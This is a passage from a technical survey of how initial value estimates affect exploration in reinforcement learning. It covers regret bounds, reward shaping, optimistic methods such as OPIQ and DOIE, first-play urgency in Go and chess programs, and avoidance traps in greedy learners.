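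The limits in such proofs are very large. For the three-state lock, with γ = 0.9, ε₁ = 0.1 and a 5% chance of failure, the formula for m requires about 61,000 samples of an action before a single update. Strehl and colleagues prove that the learner acts nearly optimally on all but a limited number of steps, and that this number grows with 1/(1 − γ)⁸, which is 100 million at γ = 0.9. These are worst-case limits, and actual learning may be much faster, but a guarantee is also little help in choosing a method. On their first lock, Lim and DeJong found that E³, a model-based method with a polynomial guarantee, was many orders of magnitude slower than Q-learning with purely random actions.

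Jin, Bubeck and colleagues (2018), in *Is Q-learning Provably Efficient?*, obtained a much better guarantee for a method that updates after every step, called UCB-H. They consider attempts of exactly H steps with rewards between 0 and 1, so no total can exceed H, and every estimate starts at H. On the t-th visit to an action at a given point in the attempt, the step size is

α = (H + 1) / (H + t)

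At t = 1 this equals 1, so the first visit erases the initial value, just as plain averaging does. UCB-H keeps exploring because it adds a count-based bonus to every target, proportional to √(H³/t) up to a logarithmic factor. The bonus is undefined at t = 0, so the initial value takes its place there. Rashid and colleagues give an equivalent description of the method, in which estimates start at 0 and H is added for any action with no visits. They also prove that, in their own variant with low initial values, removing either the value added when choosing an action or the bonus in the target can make the learner keep losing reward at a constant rate, even in simple tasks.

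The step size after the first visit also matters, because early targets include estimates for later states that are still much too high. Plain averaging gives those old targets as much weight as new ones, and the errors multiply over the H steps of an attempt. Jin and colleagues use a larger step size. With H = 10, it is 0.92 on the second visit and 0.1 on the hundredth, when plain averaging would use 0.01. They call this essential for avoiding a loss that grows exponentially with H.

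They measure this loss as regret, the reward lost compared with always acting optimally. In the table, T is the total number of steps, S the number of states and A the number of actions. The formulas omit constant and logarithmic factors and apply when T is large.

| Method | Regret |
|---|---|
| Q-learning, epsilon-greedy, initial values of 0 | at least the smaller of T and A^(H/2) in the worst case |
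| Delayed Q-learning | at most proportional to T^(4/5) |
| UCB-H | at most √(H⁴SAT) |
| UCB-B, a version with a finer bonus | at most √(H³SAT) |
| Any method whatever | at least √(H²SAT) in the worst case |

With two actions and attempts of 60 steps, A^(H/2) is about a billion, so in the worst case the epsilon-greedy learner keeps losing reward at the same rate for about a billion steps. When the number of steps grows a hundredfold, the upper limit on regret grows tenfold for UCB-H and about fortyfold for delayed Q-learning. UCB-H is within a factor of H of the best possible result, and UCB-B is within a factor of √H.

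UCB-B's limit has a second term that does not depend on T but grows steeply with the number of states, actions and steps per attempt. With ten states, two actions and ten steps per attempt, and ignoring logarithms, this term dominates until the learner has taken about 400 million steps. Researchers call the period before the good rate applies the burn-in.

Much of the later work has tried to close the remaining gap and shorten the burn-in. *Regret-Optimal Q-Learning with Low Cost for Single-Agent and Federated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) presents two Q-learning methods, one for a single learner and one for several that pool their experience. Both have nearly optimal regret and a burn-in that grows only in proportion to the number of states and actions. They also rarely change how they act, which helps where each change is hard to make. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*,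 a monograph from October 2026, notes that the best methods without a model, unlike the best ones with a model, still miss the optimal rate for some sample sizes, and that even the refined guarantees need an extremely large burn-in. The two accounts are consistent if the burn-in still rises steeply with the length of an attempt. Neither replaces optimism, and the monograph still builds its account of Q-learning on a bonus that keeps the estimates above the true values.

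### Optimism in the game 2048

All of these proofs assume a table with an entry for every state and action. The puzzle game 2048 has far too many states for such a table. The player slides numbered tiles on a 4 × 4 board, two equal tiles merge into one with twice the value, and a new tile appears at random after each move. A full table would need 18¹⁶ entries, more than 10²⁰.

Earlier programs for the game 2048 chose moves greedily and relied on the random new tiles for variety. Their developers had tried epsilon-greedy choice and another form of random choice, without success. Guei, Chen and Wu (2021), in *Optimistic Temporal Difference Learning for 2048*, used high initial values instead. Their program estimates a board's value by adding the stored weights for several small patterns of cells, and these weights start very high. Visiting a board lowers only the weights for its patterns, so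 boards with unfamiliar patterns keep high estimates.

The finished program averaged 625,377 points and reached a tile of 32,768 in 72% of games, compared with 609,104 points and 70% for the previous best program, while using 20% as many weights. The gain in score is under 3%, and the program also looked ahead several moves and included other refinements, so we can't tell from the final score how much the initial values contributed. However, Guei and colleagues report that optimism significantly improved both of the basic learning methods they tried. The way the program stores its weights probably helped, because each update changes only a few separate entries. In a neural network, training on familiar states can quickly lower the estimates for new ones.

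### Does optimism explore too much?

Osband and Van Roy argued in 2017 that optimistic methods waste effort and that posterior sampling is more efficient in practice. A posterior-sampling learner starts with a probability for each way the task might work. Before each attempt, it draws one possibility at random according to those probabilities, acts as if it were true, then updates the probabilities from the result. It occasionally tries an action that is probably bad but might be excellent, whereas an optimistic learner keeps choosing that action until the evidence rules out the excellent case.

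The problem gets worse with many states. An optimistic method typically sets a plausible upper limit for each action separately, then plans as if all the actions were at their limits at once, which is extremely unlikely. Suppose an attempt has 100 steps, and the reward at each is uncertain by about 1, independently of the others. The total is uncertain by only about 10, because most of the errors cancel, but adding up 100 separate upper limits overstates the total by about 100. The learner may spend a long time checking possibilities it could have dismissed by considering the steps together.

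Two results are consistent with this complaint. In Lim and DeJong's first task, the optimistic learner did worse than one with low initial values. In the lock that starts at 10, the learner finds the reward and then turns away from it.

The theoretical case against optimism is weaker than the practical one. According to Rashid and colleagues, Osband and Van Roy proved that posterior sampling matches any optimistic method up to a constant factor, on average over tasks drawn from the learner's initial probabilities. That guarantee no longer applies if the designer gets those probabilities wrong, whereas the limits for delayed Q-learning and UCB-H hold for every task of the stated size. Also in 2017, Agrawal and Jia proved a limit of this stricter kind for a version of posterior sampling with added optimism.

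Crude bonuses also cause part of the waste, and designers can refine them. UCB-H sets its bonus as if the value of the next state could vary over the full range from 0 to H at every step. Over a whole attempt, though, these variations add up to much less than that assumption implies. UCB-B measures how much the next state's value has actually varied and sets a smaller bonus where it has varied little. This removes a factor of √H from the regret, but it makes the rule more complicated and brings the long burn-in.

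## The initial values that nobody chose

The methods above use initial values that were chosen on purpose. Most programs get theirs as a side effect of other decisions, such as the scale of the rewards or the default settings of a neural network. These accidental values affect exploration just as much as deliberate ones.

### Adding a constant to every reward

The neural-network version of COIN makes existing estimates more optimistic by subtracting a constant from every reward. Adding a constant has the opposite effect. In a task that never ends, adding c to every reward raises every true value by c/(1 − γ) and leaves the best behavior unchanged, because every course of action gains the same total. If a designer adds 0.1 to every reward to keep the rewards positive, and γ = 0.99, an initial value of 0 becomes more pessimistic by 10.

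*Optimistic Curiosity Exploration and Conservative Exploitation with Linear Reward Shaping* (Sun, Han and colleagues, 2022) uses this effect deliberately in deep reinforcement learning, where a neural network computes the value estimates. A new network's outputs are close to 0. Adding a constant b to every reward raises all the true values by b/(1 − γ). Training the network toward these raised values produces the same errors as training a network that starts at −b/(1 − γ) toward the original values. Changing the rewards therefore changes the effective initial value without changing the network.

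They tested exploration on four grid mazes and on Mountain Car, in which an underpowered car must rock back and forth to get up a hill. Their baseline was the deep Q-network (DQN), which is Q-learning with a neural network in place of the table. Subtracting 0.5 from every reward improved the DQN.

Sun and colleagues also tried random network distillation, a popular method that gives a bonus for unfamiliar states. It measures unfamiliarity as one network's error in predicting the output of another network with fixed random weights. The bonus is meant to encourage exploration, but DQN performed worse with it than without it. At the start of training every state is unfamiliar, so the bonus is positive everywhere and acts like a positive constant. When they subtracted 1 from the bonus so that it was never positive, the method beat plain DQN, and subtracting 1.5 worked better still. The learner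 also receives the bonus only after reaching a new state, so the bonus alone can't draw a greedy learner to an action it has never taken.

For simulated robots, Sun and colleagues trained three value networks on the same experience, with rewards shifted by −0.5, 0 and +0.5, and picked one at random for each update of the robot's behavior. This beat TD3, the standard method they started from, in all five tasks. In offline learning, where the learner has only recorded experience, the useful direction was reversed, and positive shifts helped in every experiment while negative ones did harm.

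Each of these results comes from ten runs. Sun and colleagues have no theory for choosing the constant. Dey and colleagues also point out that the exploration tests combined the shift with epsilon-greedy action selection, so it is unclear how well the shift works alone.

### Reward shaping is a change of initial values

Designers often add rewards for progress, for example for getting closer to a goal. If they do this carelessly, the learner may collect the extra rewards and ignore the goal. In 1999, Ng, Harada and Russell proposed a safe form called potential-based shaping. The designer assigns each state a number Φ(s), its potential, and every move from s to s′ earns an additional reward of

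F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

No loop through states yields a net gain from these rewards, and the best behavior in the original task remains the best.

Wiewiora (2011), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, a note first published in 2003, proved that the same effect is available without any extra rewards. Compare two Q-learners with the same step size. The first starts with estimates Q0(s,a) and receives r + F at each step. The second starts with Q0(s,a) + Φ(s) and receives only r. Suppose that both go through the same experiences, and that so far their updates have changed the two tables by equal amounts, D(s,a). This is true at the start, when D is 0 everywhere. After the next move, from s to s′, the first learner's error is

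r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ max[Q0(s′,a′) + D(s′,a′)] − Q0(s,a) − D(s,a)

and the second learner's error is

r + γ max[Q0(s′,a′) + Φ(s′) + D(s′,a′)] − Q0(s,a) − Φ(s) − D(s,a)

Φ(s′) is the same for every action in s′, so it does not affect which action has the highest value, and we can move it outside the brackets as γΦ(s′). The two errors are then identical, so both tables again change by the same amount, and by induction this holds for every update.

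The two tables therefore always differ by Φ(s), which is the same for all actions in a state. Any rule that depends only on the differences between estimates, such as greedy, epsilon-greedy or Boltzmann choice, gives both learners the same probability of taking each action.

A constant reward shift is the simplest case. Müller and Kudenko (2025) note in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* that a potential of c/(γ − 1) in every state gives F = c. By Wiewiora's result, this is the same as changing every initial value by −c/(1 − γ), which agrees with the calculation above. They add a condition, which Sun and colleagues leave out, that if an attempt can end, its final state must have a potential of 0, or the shaping can change which behavior is best. Shifting every reward by the same constant breaks this condition, which is also why the neural-network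 version of COIN can penalize long attempts.

Müller and Kudenko also show that good shaping does not make the initial value irrelevant. On a 25 × 25 grid with a reward only at the goal, they set each state's potential to its true value, the best hint that a potential can give. The best action in each state then has a shaped reward of exactly 0, and every other action has a negative one. Even so, learners whose estimates started at 1 or at −1 had not converged after 100,000 steps. From 1, the learner has to try every action, perhaps several times, to see which is best. From −1, it can become stuck on whichever action it happened to try first. Starting at 0 worked quickly but took a long time to settle, because untried actions were tied with the best ones. Starting very slightly lower solved that problem. (The paper prints this value as 0.01, but its own argument requires −0.01.)

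*Automatic Reward Shaping from Confounded Offline Data*, also from 2025, objects that the equivalence holds only under "unrealistically strict conditions", since it assumes the same sequence of samples. This matters less for a tabular learner with a fixed potential, because the two learners choose each action with the same probability and so gather the same experience on average. However, the paper also cites later work on epsilon-greedy learners, which found that shaping does not speed up learning directly, and that the effect depended on how optimistic the initial values were compared with the potential.

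### Why a neural network does not stay optimistic

Rashid and colleagues point out that the usual ways of initializing a network's weights make its value estimates start around 0. If rewards are never negative, 0 is the lowest possible true value, so the default is as pessimistic as an initial value can sensibly be, even though nobody decided to make the learner cautious.

An early remedy was to keep the initial values at 0 and lower the rewards. Machado, Srinivasan and Bowling (2014), in *Domain-Independent Optimistic Initialization for Reinforcement Learning*, wanted a method that worked on Atari video games without knowing each game's scoring in advance. Their program divides every reward by the size of the first nonzero reward, then subtracts 1 − γ at every step. With discounting, the subtractions add up to 1, so an estimate of 0 amounts to expecting one more reward as large as the first.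 Before the first nonzero reward, the program doesn't need the scale because all rewards are 0.

A learner could avoid the subtractions by losing quickly, so when a game ends early, the program subtracts the discounted total for the remaining time. The optimism is also mild. If the first reward is 1 and a later one is 100, an initial value equivalent to 1 is pessimistic about the later reward.

Machado and colleagues tested the method on two games, averaging over 30 runs. In *Freeway*, the player scores by guiding a chicken across a busy road, which random moves rarely achieve. The optimistic learner found the reward sooner at both step sizes they tried. In *Private Eye*, where enemies cost points, it took much longer than the ordinary learner to learn that a state was bad. But with the larger step size, it also found bigger rewards than the ordinary learner ever did.

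Their program added up weights for the colors present in each part of the screen instead of using a neural network, so an update changed only the weights for what was on the screen at the time. As in the 2048 program, optimism remained in the weights that the program had not yet used.

In a neural network, most weights affect the estimates for many states at once. The clearest example is the output bias, a number that the network adds to its estimate for an action in every state. Setting it to 3 makes all the initial estimates close to 3. But if the states the learner visits are worth 0, training lowers the bias, which also lowers the estimates for unvisited states.

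Rashid and colleagues demonstrated the problem without reinforcement learning. They took ten networks that each had a single number as input, set the output bias to 3, and trained them all on the same data points. Afterward, the networks' outputs differed widely for inputs away from the data. A designer therefore can't predict whether the estimate for an untried action will be above or below the estimates for familiar ones, and exploration depends on that comparison.

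They then tested both simple remedies in full learning tasks. The first task is a row of 100 states. The learner starts in the second state and has 109 steps, so it can make at most five wrong moves and still collect the reward of 1 at the right end. Going left from the first state pays 0.001. In each state, a random draw at the start of training decides which of two actions leads right, so the learner can't succeed by repeating one action. DQN with a bonus for rarely visited states did not reliably find the right end. Keeping the bonus and also raising the output bias to 1 produced much better results. Subtracting a constant from every reward failed at every setting, and the learners ended up collecting the 0.001 instead.

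One remedy worked and the other failed, which is odd because the two are equivalent in a task that never ends. With the γ of 0.99 that Rashid and colleagues used, subtracting 0.1 per step has the same effect as raising the bias by 10. They tried biases of 0.1, 1 and 10, but they subtracted 0.1, 1 and 10, which correspond to biases of 10, 100 and 1,000. The subtractions may have been too large for the learner to correct for during the 100,000 steps of training. But on the second task, a maze that the learner sees as an image, both remedies had very little effect, even at their best settings.

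Sun and colleagues' successes with subtraction do not necessarily contradict this, because optimism that fades during training can still be enough for an easier task, particularly when some choices are random.

### Keeping the optimism outside the network

Rashid and colleagues' own solution, Optimistic Pessimistically Initialised Q-Learning (OPIQ), leaves the network's low start alone and adds a separate term to its output:

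Q⁺(s,a) = Q(s,a) + C / (N(s,a) + 1)ᴹ

N is the number of times the learner has taken action a in state s, C sets the size of the optimism, and M sets how fast it fades. With C = 1 and M = 2, the added amount is 1 before the first visit, 0.25 after one visit and 0.01 after nine. With M = 0.5, the added amount is still 0.32 after nine visits. Training the network on other states can't reduce this term, because N changes only when the learner takes action a in state s.

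The learner uses Q⁺ both to choose actions and to compute the bootstrapped target, with a separate value of C for each. Its reward also includes a bonus proportional to 1/√N.

In the tabular case, Rashid and colleagues prove that OPIQ has the same regret bound as UCB-H when M is at least 1, and OPIQ becomes UCB-H as M goes to infinity. For smaller M, the bound has an additional term proportional to T^(1 − M), so at M = 0.1 the bound grows almost as fast as the number of steps, T.

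In a large task, few states repeat exactly, so the program has to count similar states as one. For the row of states and the maze, it uses fixed random weights to convert each state into a short code of plus and minus signs, and counts how often each code occurs. For the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge*, it shrinks the screen to 11 × 8 cells with eight shades of gray. Some new states get no optimism if the categories are too coarse, but if they are too fine, the learner keeps exploring states that the network could already have estimated well.

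On the row of 100 states, OPIQ clearly outperformed the other methods over 20 runs. In the maze, where reaching the goal gives a reward of 10 and each attempt lasts 250 steps, it was the only one of the competing methods to find the goal within a million training steps, over eight runs. The others included epsilon-greedy DQN, random network distillation and DORA, which computes its exploration bonus with a second network. DORA's bonus faded quickly because the second network did not keep its initial values either.

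Rashid and colleagues also removed parts of OPIQ to see which ones mattered. Without the added term in the target, the learner still found the goal in the maze, although its results were less stable. When they also removed the term from the choice of action, leaving DQN with a count-based bonus, the learner never found the goal. The best setting in the maze was C = 100 for choosing actions and only 0.01 for the target. In this task, most of the benefit came from making untried actions attractive when the learner chose an action.

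*Montezuma's Revenge* is a standard test of exploration because the player has to do many things correctly before scoring any points. OPIQ reliably reached 12 rooms, significantly more than the competing methods, and scored higher. These results come from four runs at a quarter of the usual training time. The comparisons also favor OPIQ somewhat. In the maze, Rashid and colleagues tried 16 combinations of settings for OPIQ and three for the raised output bias, then reported the best of each. The extra tuning is unlikely to explain why the alternatives never found the goal, but it makes smaller differences hard to interpret.

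Lobel, Gottesman and colleagues (2022), in *Optimistic Initialization for Exploration in Continuous Control*, replaced counting with distance. In tasks such as moving a robot arm, positions and speeds vary continuously, so it is natural to ask how close a new action is to anything the learner has tried. Their method, DOIE, computes

Q⁺ = κQ + (1 − κ)Qmax, where κ = 1 / (1 + (d/d₀)²)

Here d is the distance to the nearest state and action in the learner's experience, d₀ is a scale that the designer chooses, and Qmax is an upper limit on the true value. At d = 0 the learner uses the network's estimate alone. At d = d₀ the estimate and the upper limit have equal weight, and at 3d₀ the upper limit has a weight of 90%. Comparing each new action with all past experience would be slow, so the program stores a new point only if it is far enough from the points already stored.

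Lobel and colleagues compared methods on a maze with continuous positions, where the learner has 50 steps per attempt and an ideal route takes about 25. Only DOIE and OMEGA, a method designed for tasks with a goal location, reached the goal within 2,000 attempts, and DOIE reached it nearly 300 attempts sooner. OPIQ and a raised output bias both failed, even though OPIQ had performed best in its own developers' maze. Each team chose the tasks and adjusted the rival methods itself, so neither maze shows which method is better in general. Lobel and colleagues also tested four robot-control tasks, which they made harder by starting every attempt far from the reward. DOIE learned fastest at first on three of them, and on the fourth it was behind only random network distillation.

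DOIE's upper limit need not be the same everywhere. In Mountain Car, Lobel and colleagues calculated the shortest possible time for the car to reach the goal from each position, and used it to lower the limit for distant positions. The learner then found the goal much faster. When they instead set the limit higher for positions further from the goal, learning slowed, but the learner still succeeded in all ten runs.

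Giving roughly the same hint through potential-based shaping worked much worse and solved the task in only three of ten runs. The car kept driving toward the goal to collect the shaping reward and never backed up to gain speed. Wiewiora's equivalence suggests why the two methods differ. A potential changes the effective initial values, but these can be below the true values, and training the network can change them. DOIE keeps its value estimates for unfamiliar actions near a limit that is never below the true values.

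Work from 2025 still leaves the network's own start alone. Müller and Kudenko describe adjusting initial values in deep reinforcement learning as potentially "challenging and undesirable", and shift the potential instead. They choose a constant b that adapts the rewards to the network's start:

b = (1 − γ)Qinit − r

where Qinit is the initial value and r is the ordinary reward for a step. A first step that brings no progress then leaves its estimate unchanged, while real progress raises it, so the learner follows the hints without first having to try everything.

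The correction cannot apply to a move that ends the attempt, where the mismatch can be large. With a reward of −1 per step, an initial value of 0 and γ = 0.99, every such move earns an extra 100, whether or not it reaches the goal. *Automatic Reward Shaping from Confounded Offline Data* also derives a potential from recorded data. Both papers treat a network's initial outputs as something to work around, though two papers are a small sample of current practice.

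### Unvisited moves in Go and chess programs

Game programs face the same problem during a single turn. AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess, Go and shogi, looks ahead by building a tree of possible positions. On each pass through the tree, called a playout, it picks the move with the highest value of

Q + cP√Ntotal / (1 + N)

Q is the average result of earlier playouts through that move, on a scale from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win. P is the probability that a neural network assigns to the move before any search. N is the number of playouts through the move, and Ntotal is the number through the current position. The constant c sets the strength of exploration. A move with no playouts has no results to average, so the program has to give Q a starting value, which programmers call first-play urgency.

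The problem is older than AlphaZero. *Modifications of UCT and sequence-like simulations for Monte-Carlo Go* (Wang and Gelly) describes MoGo, the first Go program to apply the upper confidence bound rule to a tree of moves. Under that rule an untried move has an infinite bonus, so the search must try every legal move once before repeating any, which is very wasteful on a large board. So Go programs began to give untried moves a fixed value instead, typically about 1.2.

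The *Alphazero Primer* in the documentation for the chess program Leela Chess Zero (Lc0) explains that AlphaZero gives unvisited moves an initial value of 0, the value of a draw. As with reward scales, 0 can be optimistic or pessimistic. It is pessimistic if the player to move is winning and the tried moves average 0.8, but optimistic if the player is losing and they average −0.8. In the losing case, the search tries every legal move, however bad, before returning to the sensible ones.

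The players alternate, so if one side is clearly ahead, the losing side is to move in about half the positions in the tree. *What the FPU?*, a programmer's blog post from 2024, estimates that starting unvisited moves at 0 wastes over 200 playouts in each such position, out of 400 to 800 for the whole search. The post also argues that setting every move to 0 contradicts the network's existing estimate of the current position, which should roughly equal the average value of its moves.

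KataGo, a Go program, starts from the position's own value instead. Wu (2019), in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*, gives the formula for an unvisited move:

Q = V − 0.2√Pexplored

where V is the average value of the current position and Pexplored is the sum of P over all the moves tried so far. If V is 0.6 and the tried moves have a combined probability of 4%, an untried move gets 0.56. Once they reach 64%, it gets 0.44. Lc0 uses a similar rule and credits it to Leela Zero, an earlier Go program. The reasoning is that the search tries the network's favorite moves first, so the remaining ones are probably worse, and increasingly so as the search goes down the list.

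Suppose the network gives an untried move a probability of 1%, and the tried moves have a combined probability of 64% and are all worth 0.8. With KataGo's c of 1.1, the exploration term for the untried move is 0.011√Ntotal. If the move's initial value is 0, this term has to make up a gap of 0.8, which takes more than 5,000 playouts. In a losing position, where the tried moves are worth −0.8, a move with the same initial value is tried almost immediately. Under KataGo's rule, the gap is 0.16 in both positions, and the move is first tried after a few hundred playouts.

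During training, KataGo adds random noise to P at the root of the tree to discover unexpected moves. When it does this, it also removes the reduction at the root, so every untried move there starts at the position's own value.

There is less evidence of how much the initial value affects playing strength. The figure of 200 wasted playouts is an estimate from the search formula, not a match result. It is plausible for a game like Go, where a position can have more than 200 legal moves. Lc0's primer explains the rule but doesn't report any matches. KataGo surpassed a comparable program, ELF OpenGo, with about a fiftieth of the computing power, but Wu changed many parts of the training process at once, so that result is weak evidence of the effect of first-play urgency.

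## How low initial values keep a learner away for good

A learner that collects its own data corrects its overestimates more reliably than its underestimates. If its estimate for an action is too high, it takes the action, and the lower-than-expected reward brings the estimate down. If the estimate is too low, the learner does something else, so it never receives the reward that would raise the estimate. *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* (Denrell, 2024) attributes a general tendency to underestimate to this asymmetry. The asymmetry exists only because the learner's estimates affect what it samples. In offline learning, no new visits are possible, so overestimates go uncorrected too.

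An avoidance trap is a false low estimate that lasts because it keeps the learner from collecting evidence against it. A learner can start in such a trap because its initial values are too low, or fall into one later through bad luck. High initial values only prevent the learner from starting in a trap.

### Trapped from the start

In the earlier example, A always gives a reward of 0.1 and B always gives 1. If a greedy learner starts both estimates at 0 and picks A first, it never tries B, because A's estimate rises above 0 and stays there while B's remains at 0. Rashid and colleagues point out that if the learner breaks the first tie at random, this happens in half of all runs, and in those runs the learner receives 0.9 less on every step than it would by choosing B.

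An initial value of 0.2 would have prevented the trap, even though it is very pessimistic for an action worth 1. With α = 0.5, the first pull of A lowers its estimate to 0.15, so the learner tries B next, and B's estimate rises to 0.6. Any initial value above 0.1 works, because the first pull of A then lowers A's estimate. With any initial value below 0.1, whether 0.09 or −1,000, the first pull raises A's estimate and the learner keeps choosing A.

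If A gave a reward of 0.5, an initial value of 0.2 for another option would be too low for the learner to try it. The better the option already in use, the higher that initial value has to be. *Biased Preferences Through Exploitation* reports a similar pattern in people, whose early bias toward one of two options lasted when most outcomes were good but not when most were bad.

A very small difference in initial estimates can determine whether a greedy learner ever visits a state. Daswani and Leike (2015) give an example with two states in *A Definition of Happiness for Reinforcement Learning Agents*. In the first state, the learner can stay for a reward of 0 or move to the second for a reward of −1. In the second state, it can get a reward of 2 on every step. With γ = 0.5, the second state is worth 2/(1 − 0.5) = 4, so moving is worth −1 + 0.5 × 4 = 1. If the estimate for staying starts at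 0 and the estimate for moving starts at −0.01, a greedy learner stays forever. If the estimate for moving starts at +0.01, the learner moves on its first step.

Such slight optimism is enough for only one visit. With the step size of 0.1 that Daswani and Leike use, the negative reward for moving lowers the estimate for moving to about −0.09, because the learner has not yet learned the second state's value. The learner never has to go back in their example, but if something returned it to the first state, it would stay there. This would happen even after it had learned that the second state is worth 4, because Q-learning updates the estimate for moving only when the learner moves.

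### Why occasional random actions help little at depth

With two actions and ε = 0.1, an epsilon-greedy learner takes the action with the lower estimate on 5% of its steps, so it soon escapes a trap that takes only one such action to leave.

The chance shrinks quickly if the better reward is several steps away. In the combination lock with ten states, suppose choosing "return" in the first state gives a reward of 0.001. Once the learner has found this reward, "return" has the higher estimate in every state it has explored, because going forward only delays the next 0.001. To open the lock, the learner has to choose the action with the lower estimate ten times in a row, which has a probability of 0.05¹⁰, or about 1 in 10¹³. At a million attempts per second, this would take almost four months on average.

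A learner that flipped a coin for every move would succeed once in 1,024 attempts, so the estimates make success ten billion times less likely. Raising ε to 0.5 improves the chance to about one in a million, but half of all choices are then random, even after the learner has found the best route.

These odds apply once the learner prefers "return" in all ten states. In a state it has never visited, both estimates are still 0, so it goes forward half the time and may get through early by luck. But Rashid and colleagues found that DQN with epsilon-greedy choice failed to explore much of a row of 100 states with a reward of 0.001 near the start. They had lowered ε to 0.01 during training, which reduces the chance of taking the action with the lower estimate to 0.5% per step.

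### Bad luck and the hot stove effect

A learner that starts with high estimates can also fall into an avoidance trap. Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, call this the hot stove effect. The name comes from Mark Twain's remark that a cat that has sat on a hot stove lid will never sit on one again, even a cold one.

Suppose a safe option always pays 0, which the learner knows, and a risky option pays +3 or −1 with equal odds, so its true value is 1. The learner is greedy, α is 0.5, and its estimate for the risky option starts at 2. If the first two pulls of the risky option both lose, the estimate drops to 0.5 and then to −0.25, and the learner switches to the safe option. It gets no further payouts from the risky option, so the estimate stays at −0.25.

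Two losses in a row always have this effect. The estimate is always below 3, because it starts below 3 and no payout is higher. One loss takes it below (3 − 1)/2 = 1, and another takes it below (1 − 1)/2 = 0. A learner that keeps pulling will eventually lose twice in a row, after six pulls on average. Only 14% of such learners still choose the risky option after ten pulls, and 1.7% after twenty. An initial value of 10 delays this slightly, because the learner then needs four losses in a row at the start, but every pull halves the weight of that initial value.

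A smaller step size helps more. With α = 0.1, an estimate of 1 falls below 0 only after seven losses in a row or a longer stretch of mostly losses. Such a stretch is still certain to come, but usually much later.

With plain averaging, abandoning the better option is no longer certain. The learner switches to the safe option when its total winnings from the risky one fall below 0. Let q be the probability that this ever happens. Half the time the first pull loses, and it happens at once. Otherwise the total rises to 3 and has to fall by four steps of 1 instead of one, which has a probability of q⁴. So

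q = 1/2 + q⁴/2

The solution below 1 is about 0.54, so just over half of these learners abandon the better option for good, and the rest keep choosing it. Keskin and Zeevi (2017), in *On Incomplete Learning and Certainty-Equivalence Control*, make the general point that in most settings, a learner that always chooses the lever with the highest average so far has a positive probability of settling on an inferior one. They credit Herbert Robbins with identifying the problem in 1952. Robbins proposed scheduling some experiments in advance, which the learner carries out whatever its estimates are.

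Random choices end the avoidance, but the learner can still spend most of its time avoiding the better option. With α = 0.5 and ε = 0.1, it tries the risky option about once every 20 steps while it prefers the safe one. Half of these tries win, and one win restores its preference for the risky option, so avoidance lasts 40 steps on average. The preference for the risky option then lasts just over six steps on average. The learner therefore prefers the worse option 86% of the time and earns about 0.17 per step, when it could earn 1.

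Denrell and March argue that this process can make people and organizations look averse to risk and resistant to change even if they have no such attitudes. The process is biased against both risky and new alternatives because a learner may drop them before it has enough experience to judge them. They find that slower or less precise adaptation and less reliable memory all reduce this bias. However, these changes also keep the learner longer with alternatives that really are bad. Denrell and March show that sampling alone can produce apparent caution, but not how much of the caution in any actual organization comes from it.

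Learners can also favor a risky option for a while if its losses are rare. Suppose an option pays 1 nine times out of ten and −10 otherwise, so its true value is −0.1. A learner with α = 0.5 and an initial estimate of 2 keeps choosing it over a safe option that pays 0 until the first loss. After six pulls, 53% of such learners have not had a loss and still choose the worse option. They eventually have a loss and switch to the safe option, whereas learners who abandoned the option whose true value is 1 never return to it.

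### Reduced sampling is enough

In practice, a low opinion of something often reduces encounters with it without ending them. A company that prefers graduates of one university may still hire a few from another. Denrell proves that the bias remains in such cases. In his main example, the payouts follow a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The learner takes two samples, then ten more if their average is positive or only one more if it is negative. It then averages all the samples.

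If the first two samples average 1, the ten new ones reduce the expected final average to 2/12, or about 0.17. If the first two average −1, the single new one raises the expected final average only to −2/3, or about −0.67. Good and bad starts are equally likely, but bad ones affect the final average more. Across all learners, the mean final average is −0.141, and 58.7% of learners end with a negative average. With a standard deviation of 5, the mean final average is −0.705 because the first two samples then tend to be more extreme.

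Denrell extends the result to any distribution of payouts, provided that the learner always takes more samples after a better first average. He also proves it for updates with a constant step size, even if the initial value is exactly right. If learners instead took more samples after a bad start, they would overestimate on average. The bias from averaging disappears as the number of samples grows, so it mainly affects learners with little experience, whereas a greedy learner's avoidance is permanent.

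A learner that applies Bayes' rule, the formula for updating probabilities on new evidence, takes the size of its sample into account. Denrell proves that the beliefs of such learners, averaged over all the options they might face, equal the true average. However, if the payouts and the initial beliefs both follow bell curves, more than half of the learners end up with beliefs below that average. The minority above it are further from it, so the beliefs still average to the true value.

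### When an optimal learner stops trying

A greedy learner places no value on what it could find out. Economists have studied whether a learner that plans ahead, and counts the future benefit of information, eventually discovers the best option. Their example was a seller who does not know how many customers would buy at each price.

In *A two-armed bandit theory of market pricing*, Rothschild (1974) assumed that a seller chooses from a finite set of prices, sells forever, discounts future profits and follows the best possible policy given its initial beliefs. He showed that even this seller has a positive probability of failing to identify the best price, which he called incomplete learning.

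A simplified case shows why this can be optimal. Suppose A always pays 0.5, while B pays either 1 every time or 0 every time. The learner gives a probability of p to the good version of B, and a single try would settle the question. Always choosing A is worth 0.5/(1 − γ). Trying B once and then keeping the better option is worth

[p + (1 − p) × 0.5γ] / (1 − γ)

This is the larger of the two only if

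p > 0.5(1 − γ) / (1 − 0.5γ)

A learner that plans ahead should try B if p is above about 9% at γ = 0.9, or above about 1% at γ = 0.99. For a greedy learner, the threshold is 50%. Planning ahead therefore makes the learner much more willing to explore, but as long as it discounts the future, some initial beliefs are too pessimistic to justify even one try.

Results in Rothschild's problem are noisy because some customers buy and others do not. A learner that starts with a fairly favorable belief about B may have a run of bad results, after which B no longer seems worth trying. It then stops trying B, so it gets no more evidence and never revises its belief. Harrison, Keskin and Zeevi (2010), in *Bayesian Dynamic Pricing Policies*, call the discounting "crucial" to results of this type.

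*Incomplete Learning from Endogenous Data in Dynamic Allocation* (Brezzi and Lai, 2000) extended the finding to a general class of bandit problems. The optimal policy gives each lever a score, the Gittins index, which depends only on the learner's beliefs about that lever and on the discount factor. Pulling one lever provides no information about the others, so a lever's score stays fixed while the learner isn't pulling it. The learner never returns to a lever if the one in use keeps a higher score.

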